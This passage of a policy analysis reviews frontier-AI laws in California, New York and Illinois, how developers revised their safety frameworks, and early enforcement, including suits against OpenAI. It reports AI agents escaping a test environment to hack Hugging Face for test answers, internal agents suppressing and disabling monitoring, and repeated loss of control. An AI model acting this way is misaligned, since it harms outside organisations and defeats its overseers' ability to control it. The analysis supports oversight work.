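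City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul's proposal had included California's 15-day deadline, but the bill's sponsors got the 72-hour deadline restored, along with the stronger wording on safety plans and the new office. Bores told the outlet that this proved SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

Hochul's official explanation was that the bill would "impose broad compliance obligations" on large models "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*). This is a reasonable complaint about the deployment ban, because the bill never defined an unreasonable risk, and a company could not have known in advance which risks a court would find unreasonable. It doesn't explain why the maximum penalty fell by 90%, or why the law stopped covering imitations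 of frontier models, even though the bill gave an exact cost for them.

Her other stated aim, quoted in Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, was a "unified benchmark" with California. That aim explains more of the changes, including the shared definitions, the revenue threshold and most of the fall in penalties. It also makes New York weaker evidence, because if the state dropped its ban mainly to match SB 53, it copied California's compromise rather than independently arriving at the limits of existing practice.

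### Whether the cuts followed existing practice

The results only partly match the ratification view. Frameworks and reports on new models, which leading developers already published, survived in both states, but yearly audits did not. However, incident reports and summaries of internal risk also survived, although they went beyond existing practice and business groups objected to the details of both.

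The deployment ban would also have been only partly new. Many developers' frameworks already promised a pause in some circumstances, and both states can penalise a company for breaking a firm promise to pause. Under the ban, a court could also have rejected the company's own judgement of when a model is too dangerous.

Most of the deleted duties would have given outsiders a similar power. Courts would have judged whether a company had taken reasonable care, and auditors would have checked its compliance. The surviving duties mainly require companies to publish information, report it to officials or keep their own promises. The ratification view holds that developers kept control of the substance and that the laws mostly made existing practice compulsory. The drafting history therefore supports the first claim more strongly than the second.

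Bills can also shrink because sponsors often ask for more than they expect to get, so that they have something to give up. SB 1047's audits may have been added partly for this reason, since the California State Assembly's 2024 analysis shows that a committee proposed them, with a start in 2028, only after the bill had passed the Senate. The lower penalties are also weak evidence about developers' existing practice, because developers had faced no penalty of this type before.

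Some lawmakers thought existing practice was not enough. California's legislature passed SB 1047 and New York's passed the deployment ban, but the governors rejected them. Both governors had to consider an industry based in or expanding in their state, and Newsom noted in his veto message that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are in California. With different governors, either state might have had a law that let courts judge whether safeguards were adequate, so the final texts reflect a close political contest more than a general agreement to leave the substance to developers.

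### The return of outside audits

Illinois provides the best evidence that cut provisions can come back. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026, was modelled largely on the California and New York laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But it also requires yearly outside audits, which have "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). These audits start in 2028, two years before the audits deleted from California's bill would have begun.

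The act passed the Illinois House by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, MeriTalk reported. Particle News, in *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, while trade groups criticized it out of concern about liability, audit standards and the effect on open-source developers. The site also reports that the bill set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, as New York's law does.

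Illinois enacted an audit requirement only ten months after California deleted one from its bill. This fits the temporary-phase view better, because a later legislature went further once the basic law had been tested elsewhere. The two companies' support complicates this reading, because if leading developers had come to regard audits as affordable, Illinois may have required something they were already willing to do. The auditors also check only whether companies keep their own commitments.

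California has since restored part of what it dropped. In September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a system of organisations to assess AI models and requires them to have suitable expertise and be independent of the companies they assess. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, presents the bill as carrying out one of the working group's main recommendations. Developers can choose whether to hire these organisations. If enough do, a future bill to make audits compulsory would face less opposition, since the companies would already be paying for them.

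The stricter penalties have not returned. Illinois set the same maximums as New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The main duties in the Illinois act are disclosure, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and audits. They do not include the shutdown requirement or the ban on deploying dangerous models. Audits could still make such a ban easier to enforce later, because a court deciding whether a risk was unreasonable could compare several years of independent reports.

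## How developers changed their safety policies once the laws applied

Developers can still rewrite the safety frameworks that SB 53 makes them follow. When they changed an existing commitment, they loosened it about three times out of four, both before and after the law took effect in January 2026. Microsoft attributed one such change to its regulatory obligations. Anthropic, which made the largest revision, blamed competition and the lack of stronger rules.

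### How the Silent Revision study traced the changes

In *Silent Revision* (2026), Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks. The study covers twelve pairs of versions and 710 commitments, including new ones. A commitment is any statement that the company does, will or may do something, however weakly worded. Zhu coded each one in three steps:

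1. *Find the same commitment in the later version.* The company may have kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to another document or a section of non-binding recommendations. A commitment with no earlier counterpart is an addition.
2. *Decide whether the change is material.* It must alter what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who carries it out, how firmly it binds, what the company discloses or what follows from a test result. Changing "will" to "may" is material, but rewording at the same strength is not.
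3. *Check the company's own account of the revision,* such as a changelog or announcement. The account fully identifies a change if readers could learn from it that the commitment, or a specific group it belongs to, changed in that direction. If the account names the subject but not the direction, it identifies the change only partly.

Google DeepMind had defined one capability threshold as a substantial increase in the pace of AI progress, such as a doubling, from its 2020–2024 rate. In September 2025 the company removed the example and the dates, leaving only "historical rates" as the baseline. The company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu coded the change as a weakening that the company had only partly identified.

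### What the companies changed

The table lists the twelve revisions in order. The last column gives the share of material changes that the company did not fully identify in its account.

| Revision | Date | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not fully identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0 | October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| xAI (draft) | February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No account |
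| OpenAI 2 | April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| xAI | August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | No account |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| xAI | December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | No account |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Anthropic 3.0 | February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1 | April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Meta 2 | April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
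| xAI | June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | No account |
| Naver 2.0 | July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. These include changes that made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another, which Zhu counted as weakening it. Without those cases, the share is still 70%.

The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. If every addition counts as an improvement, slightly less than half of all material changes were loosening. That assumption is probably too generous, because a new promise to publish a report may not make up for a lost promise to withhold a dangerous model. A count of commitments therefore can't show whether a framework became weaker overall.

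Companies published some account of what had changed for eight of the revisions. Those eight contained 392 material changes, and the companies did not fully identify 252 of them (64%). They partly identified 134 and did not mention 118. The 64% excludes xAI's 88 changes because xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. Counting those changes as unidentified would raise the share to 71%.

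Companies were less open about loosening commitments than about tightening them. They failed to fully identify 70% of the weakenings and 52% of the strengthenings. They left out similar shares entirely, 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, so the difference comes mainly from accounts that mention a subject without saying that the company loosened its commitment. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the changes, since changelog writers may be keener to describe what is new.

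Such an account may satisfy the law, because SB 53 and the EU Code require a company to explain a revision but not to list each commitment it has changed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old text would meet most of this requirement. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of several smaller revisions. The one Zhu checked showed all five material changes, although the changelogs published with it fully identified only three. Anthropic did not publish a marked-up copy of version 3.0, its largest revision.

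### Before and after 1 January 2026

Before SB 53 took effect, companies published three safety policy revisions with an account of what had changed. In those accounts, they omitted or only partly identified 60% of the material changes. In the five such revisions published afterwards, the figure was 67%. The share of changes to existing commitments that loosened them fell from 78% to 72%, based on six revisions in each period.

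Neither difference establishes the law's effect. All the changes in a revision come from one company and one changelog, so the hundreds of changes can't be counted as independent observations. The disclosure comparison is effectively three revisions against five, so one unusual changelog could account for the gap.

The two periods also cover different companies. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind published an account in both. Anthropic's unidentified share rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. The weakening figures depend heavily on Anthropic, whose version 3.0 accounted for 56 of the 117 loosening changes made after January 2026. Excluding Anthropic's revisions lowers the share that loosened a commitment from 76% to 60%. The lower share might mean that the law restrained the other companies, but it could equally reflect which companies happened to revise their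 frameworks that year.

Companies were also under legal pressure before 1 January. EU duties had applied since August 2025, and companies had known since September what SB 53 would require. Still, the figures show that requiring companies to justify changes did not by itself make most of those changes visible.

### How reliable the coding is

Language models did much of the coding of the commitments and all of the independent checks on it. One of Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first pass, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually and spot-checked the rest. Claude models repeated the coding three times, recoded the disputed rows without seeing the earlier answers, and recoded a sample of 50. Since Anthropic is among the companies studied, a bias towards Anthropic in these models could have made its revisions look better than they were.

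The finding that most changes loosened commitments held up well in the sample of 50, where two other Claude models put the share at 77% and 78%, compared with 85% under Zhu's codes. The models agreed much less about whether a company had fully or only partly identified a change, and their agreement with Zhu on this was below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The share of changes that companies had not mentioned at all fell from 53% in an earlier round of coding to 30% in the final round. The 64% figure changed less, having started at 67%.

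### Anthropic's separate legal and voluntary policies

Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with SB 53 and other regulation. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control, as well as model security and incident response. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. Anthropic describes the policy as its view of best practice, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" legal requirements.

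This separation probably limits what California can enforce. If Anthropic broke a promise that appeared only in its voluntary policy, it would probably not violate SB 53's duty to follow the compliance framework, although a materially false public statement could still expose it to liability. Anthropic praised the law in December for preventing companies from quietly abandoning commitments, but that protection is therefore much stronger for commitments in the compliance framework than for those in the voluntary policy.

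Anthropic also changed its legal compliance framework to match its voluntary policy. In July 2026, according to the changelog that Zhu reproduces, it revised the framework's threshold for automated AI research to align with the latest Responsible Scaling Policy. The law required Anthropic to have a threshold, but the company's own policy determined where it was set. Anthropic had also removed the framework's three earlier versions from the site that hosts it, so outsiders could not check the changelog against them.

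### Version 3.0 of the voluntary policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, less than eight weeks after SB 53 did. It divides safeguards into those Anthropic plans to provide whatever its competitors do and those it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to adopt alone.

| Subject | Earlier policy | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that Anthropic cannot reduce to an acceptable level | Pause training or release | No general promise to pause |
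| Existing protections against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Anthropic will maintain or improve them |
| Security against theft by state-level attackers | A commitment for future models | A recommendation for the industry |
| First threshold for automated AI research | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | A model can compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
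| Timing of full risk assessments | After a fourfold increase in effective computation or six months of improvements | A report every three to six months |

Anthropic's old promise to pause was weaker than it sounded. A footnote already let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protections, as Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. Many readers still took the promise as binding, and Anthropic did not correct them.

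In version 3.0, Anthropic keeps two narrower promises to delay. The first applies if it has a model that could dramatically speed up AI research and clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development or release until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies if every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic's are worse. Anthropic itself judges whether either situation applies.

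The new policy also adds a requirement that Anthropic publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must estimate the overall danger from Anthropic's models and explain why their benefits justify it. The reports also cover unreleased models that pose significantly more risk than public ones. An outside expert must review a report if it concerns a highly capable model and leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. Williams and Freund think the reports add significant value, but note that Anthropic mostly sets its own goals and assesses its own progress.

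Anthropic publishes a Roadmap of safety goals that it intends to meet but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the outside participants in its reward programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company completed this on 6 October, almost three months early. A non-binding goal can therefore lead to real work, although Anthropic itself judged whether it had met this one.

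The announcement of version 3.0 explained at length why Anthropic had dropped the general promise to pause, but Zhu found no mention of the removal of a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards. The announcement also did not mention that commitments on security audits had moved to the compliance framework. The commitment to independent testing gained legal force there but became less specific. The earlier text expected independent tests by renowned experts, while the compliance framework says that the company's security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed".

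### Anthropic's reasons

The main reason Anthropic gives is a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses development to build safeguards while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the one that paused may lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but said it was likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

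Politics was another reason. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes the company as saying that government policy had shifted towards competitiveness and economic growth, while safety discussions had "yet to gain meaningful traction at the federal level". Anthropic's old policy also gave it an incentive to deny that a model had reached a dangerous level, because an admission would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

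In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic says the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to oversee all the relevant developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate. SB 53 gives no one that power. On this account, Anthropic loosened its policy because the law was too weak to bind its competitors, not because the law had made its voluntary promises unnecessary.

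This argument is coherent, but it is also convenient for a company that wants to keep releasing models. Williams and Freund reply that if regulation is the only solution, Anthropic should campaign for it harder than it has. They also worry that other companies will cite the change to justify weakening their own promises without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, asks why anyone else should make a commitment Anthropic says it can't make. Williams and Freund still think dropping the promise openly was better than keeping one the company would probably have broken.

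Even after dropping the promise, Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. SB 53 did not require this pause and does not stop Anthropic from ending it.

### Whether the law became a floor or a reason to loosen

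SB 53 kept some of Anthropic's coverage in place. Version 3.0 of its voluntary policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks and no longer mentions cyber operations. Anthropic's compliance framework still covers all of these, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes them.

Meta also looks more like a company building up to a legal minimum. Meta, which scored 21% in the SaferAI study, added 57 commitments in April 2026, far more than any other company in a single revision. SB 53 may explain some of them, because it requires frameworks to address ten subjects. But Meta also relaxed its rule for models with a "high" risk of enabling a catastrophe. It previously would not release them outside the company, and now it can if it has strong evidence that its protections reduce the risk to a moderate level. Meta announced this change clearly in its changelog, and SB 53 did not prevent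 it.

xAI tightened its framework shortly before the law took effect and loosened it afterwards. Of the nine material changes it made on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, eight strengthened or added a commitment. Six months later it made 44 more, and 24 of those weakened, removed or relocated one. The company had promised not to deploy a model that gave dishonest answers at least half the time on a test called MASK. The June version replaced this limit with a general statement that xAI applies acceptance criteria to each "systemic risk", the EU's term. Zhu found no published explanation of the revision.

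The most direct evidence that a legal minimum can lead a company to lower its own standard is a small change Microsoft made to its framework. It had promised to discuss improvements to the framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, the minimum that SB 53 and the Code both set. Microsoft wrote in its changelog that the aim was "to align with regulatory obligations".

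SB 53 sets minimum requirements mainly for the subjects a framework must cover and the procedures a company must follow. The strongest voluntary commitments, such as Anthropic's promise to pause, went well beyond those requirements, so companies could drop them without breaking the law. This fits the ratification view's prediction that leading companies can loosen their policies, but not its prediction that they would change little. Meta's additions better fit the temporary-phase view, under which companies that are behind should improve once the law applies.

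### OpenAI's request for a stricter law

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, then asked California to strengthen it on 21 August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, describes OpenAI as the first major laboratory to call for changes to the law. A month before the request, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules, but OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily.

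OpenAI asked for two changes that would require developers to monitor frontier models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout a model's development. OpenAI defined these incidents narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition closely fits the Hugging Face attack, but it might not cover a model that sabotaged its own developer's research.

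*OpenAI закликає Каліфорнію посилити законопроект про безпеку штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company also had a political reason. Without substantial federal legislation, it now supports what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that could become a national standard. A company that expects rules in many states has an interest in making them similar and in helping to write the first version.

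Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, warned that the changes could create a regulatory "moat" protecting OpenAI and other established companies from competition. He argued that smaller developers would struggle to pay for the extra staff, technology and internal reviews (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI made much the same point when it opposed state rules in 2025, writing that large firms could absorb compliance costs but young companies often could not. It now says its own new protections have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

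The strength of Kimura's objection depends on which companies the amendments would cover. If the new duties kept SB 53's revenue threshold, most start-ups would be exempt, and the cost would fall mainly on OpenAI's large rivals. Rivals without similar monitoring would have to build it, while OpenAI had already paid for much of its own. Kimura accepts that the protections could be necessary even if they give OpenAI an advantage.

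The request fits the ratification view, because a developer adopted a safeguard first and then asked the state to require it of others. Granting it would still change what kind of law SB 53 is, because one particular protection would become compulsory whether or not a company's framework included it.

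## The enforcement record so far

As of early December 2026, neither California nor the European Union had announced a penalty under its new rules for frontier models. California has sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents, but under general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. A watchdog group has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and no public case has followed. The EU is still collecting information.

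### The Midas Project's complaints under SB 53

OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework called for safeguards against a model acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

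OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework. It said the framework requires the extra safeguards only for a model that combines high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests, and that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

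The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure the new model lacked the ability to complete tasks autonomously, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for it. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI partly concedes the first point, since it says it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. The second is harder to answer, because a framework does little to restrain a company that can decide what a rule means on the day it applies. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups that sponsored SB 53, did not find the text ambiguous.

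The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with the law. In it, OpenAI promises to assess each new model for the four risks in the EU Code of Practice: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each model gets a risk tier from one to three in each category, and each tier has its own safeguards. SB 53 doesn't mention manipulation, but California may be able to enforce OpenAI's promise on it because OpenAI included it in the framework.

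In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times during the year. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no risk tiers in the reports on the GPT-5.6 preview (June), the full GPT-5.6 (July) or GPT-6 Astra (September). OpenAI instead assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. But the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control.

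OpenAI again said it was confident it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices "align with specific regulatory requirements". This defence is odd because SB 53 requires a company to follow its published framework, and a framework that only describes how other practices fit the law would give the company little to follow.

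The September complaint should be easier for an official to check than the February one, because it depends less on what a sentence means and more on whether OpenAI took a step it had promised. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers without publishing them, in which case the Attorney General would need internal records to decide. SB 53 separately requires large developers to summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a model, so saying nothing about loss of control could be a problem even if OpenAI did assign the tiers. Three proven violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

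### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. The attack involved about 700 agents and lasted roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test.

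California said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law counts loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that the narrower law had been a mistake.

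A company can also break SB 53 by departing from its own framework, even if no incident meets the reporting threshold. OpenAI's framework covered loss of control, so the state could have examined whether the company's tests followed that framework.

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. His office's notice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), says it was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with California law. Bonta already had some leverage over OpenAI. When he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to a Politico report summarised in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates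 OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the non-profit OpenAI Foundation. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws:

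- *The Unfair Competition Law* prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.
- *The public nuisance statute* lets the state act against interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share.

Neither the caption nor the opening paragraphs, which set out the state's case, mention SB 53. Reports of the suit by Xinhua and the Associated Press don't describe an SB 53 claim either. The state is probably not seeking SB 53's own penalties, because a demand for them would normally appear in the caption. SB 53 could still matter indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law lets the state treat a violation of another law as an "unlawful" business practice. The caption doesn't show which laws California accuses OpenAI of breaking under that provision.

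#### What the state alleges

Part of the state's case is that OpenAI misled the public when it said that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state alleges that the company missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face reported the attack days later. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and continued testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.

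The nuisance claim does not depend on OpenAI's promises. OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases, but the state says it deliberately leaves them out or removes them during training and experiments. Bonta argues that testing models without safeguards in a flawed environment made an attack foreseeable. His press release, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), says the public should not have to pay to protect itself from the company's experiments.

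OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, Xinhua reports. The state accuses the company of refusing to give details of the rest and of answering subpoenas mostly with blog posts, public information and redacted messages. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report the other incidents if, like the Hugging Face attack, they hurt nobody.

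Another piece of the state's evidence may fit SB 53 better. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Under SB 53, a model's deception of its developer can be reportable even if nobody is hurt, but only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Whether the agents' behavior met that standard depends on the details of the episode and on how officials interpret "materially".

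#### Why the state may have preferred older laws

The penalties alone would not explain the choice. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so it would take 400 violations to reach the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. It would be far higher if the court counted every misled customer instead.

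In other ways, the older laws offer more than SB 53. California wants a court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them, and end the nuisance, whereas SB 53's main sanction is a fine. The Unfair Competition Law also covers misleading statements wherever a company makes them, including in blog posts and advertisements. The state doesn't have to show that the attack threatened 50 lives or $1 billion in damage.

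In the nuisance claim, California is asking a judge to decide whether OpenAI's precautions were good enough. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have given courts a similar role through its duty of reasonable care. The bill listed factors to consider, so a court applying nuisance law would have less guidance. The state also had to wait for an attack, or at least had a much stronger case after one.

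#### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. He also said the company had cooperated constructively with the Attorney General, which contradicts the state's account of how OpenAI answered the subpoenas.

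The complaint that OpenAI was singled out has some truth. Anthropic has also had incidents, including a false tip that one of its models sent to the Philadelphia police. But a competitor's similar problem does not make OpenAI's statements about its own safeguards accurate, so this is a weak answer to the deception claim. It could help more against the nuisance claim if the court compares OpenAI's precautions with those of other developers. Industry practice would then influence the legal standard, as employers' grievance procedures did in discrimination law.

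OpenAI said it was also changing its testing by setting up more isolated environments, tightening restrictions on internet access and adding monitoring. Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that the company had asked in August for SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards". That request is hard to reconcile with any argument that the existing rules were sufficient.

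### The EU's first requests and inquiries

The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August, three weeks after it gained its enforcement powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers. He describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative, and says the Office now expects companies to have their documents ready and to have either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply.

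Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55 of the AI Act, such as testing their models and reporting serious incidents. The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build products on other companies' models. It appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its own testing.

These requests differ from anything California has done publicly under SB 53. The AI Office asked how a company manages its risks without waiting for an attack or a complaint. But a request for information is only a first step, and a company may answer it with a well-organised file without making any model safer.

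Euronews reported in October that the EU is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that hacked outside organisations (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The inquiry raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape from a test. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. According to California's complaint, OpenAI's agents ran on experimental versions of its models, and that would favour applying the exemption.

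However, the exemption may not apply if the tested version of Sol counts as the same model that customers could already use. Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, was among the models that escaped, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but this argument looks weaker because OpenAI meant its test to stay inside an isolated environment. A narrow reading of the exemption would bring more laboratory work under the Act, while a broad one could leave a company with fewer duties for an unprotected experimental model than for the safer version it sells.

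The timing of OpenAI's attack further complicates the inquiry. It took place in July, when the EU duties already applied but the Commission could not yet enforce them. By early December, the EU had announced no fine or finding of a violation against either company.

The AI Office's evaluation unit has 36 staff, Stan reports. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies. That would leave two to seven people per company if the unit had no other work. For comparison, one outside tester spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in part of Anthropic's internal monitoring system. The unit is probably large enough to examine a few models closely, but not to check everything companies tell it.

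California also needs technical staff. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that the state's Attorney General planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Such staff could help the state judge whether OpenAI's choice of autonomy tests was reasonable, which an investigator can't learn from the framework alone.

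### State suits over chatbots

Other states have used similar laws to sue OpenAI over present harms, starting with Florida on 1 June. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) relies on public nuisance and the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. It names both OpenAI and Altman as defendants, and alleges that ChatGPT helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves and made children addicted.

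OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for teenagers and promoted it for tasks such as managing healthcare and running a farm. In its lawsuit, Florida first argues that these advertisements did not disclose that the chatbot can be wrong, and it cites an international study in which AI chatbots made errors in about 45% of answers about world events. The state is asking the court to stop the alleged deception and end what it calls a dangerous nuisance.

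Boone reports that at least eight states had cases against OpenAI over ChatGPT by the time California sued. The states allege that the chatbot harms children, gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI said in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

The Florida and California suits are similar. Both states compare what OpenAI said about safety with what its products or models allegedly did, and both add a nuisance claim that does not require a broken promise. The suits differ mainly in what the states have to prove. Florida has to connect a chatbot's words to something a person later did, such as a shooting. California can point to an attack that the agents carried out themselves, so the cause is clearer. The damage so far is much smaller, though, and much of California's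 case concerns what similar agents might do in the future.

Neither suit needed a law written for AI, so the amount of state AI legislation only partly shows how well people are protected from either kind of risk. A state without a frontier-model law could still bring a deception case over an AI company's safety claims if the company misled people in that state.

### Promises and public standards

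Officials can hold a company to its own promises or to a standard that applies regardless of what it promised. The table shows how they have used each approach in the main cases.

| Case | The company's own promise | A public standard |
|---|---|---|
| Midas Project's complaints under SB 53 | Did OpenAI follow its safety frameworks? | Little beyond the duties to publish and to be truthful |
| California's suit | Did OpenAI test its models as securely as it said? | Did its testing unfairly or unreasonably endanger others? |
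| Florida's suit | Is ChatGPT as safe and reliable as OpenAI advertised? | Is ChatGPT an unfair product or a public nuisance? |
| EU information requests | Has a company that signed the Code done what it agreed to do? | Has the company met the AI Act's duties, whether or not it signed? |

Promises are easier to enforce because the company has already written the rule, and an investigator only has to compare the text with what happened. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this division of work, in which companies design their own risk practices and government bodies verify their claims about them. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, calls SB 53's minimum low because a company may adopt any plan it likes.

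However, a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less or writing vaguely. If OpenAI's framework had never mentioned safeguards against misalignment, the Midas Project would have had no basis for its February complaint. Vague wording helps somewhat less under deception law, because a court asks whether the public was likely to be misled, so a company can't rely only on what it privately meant. But deception law can't stop a company from saying nothing.

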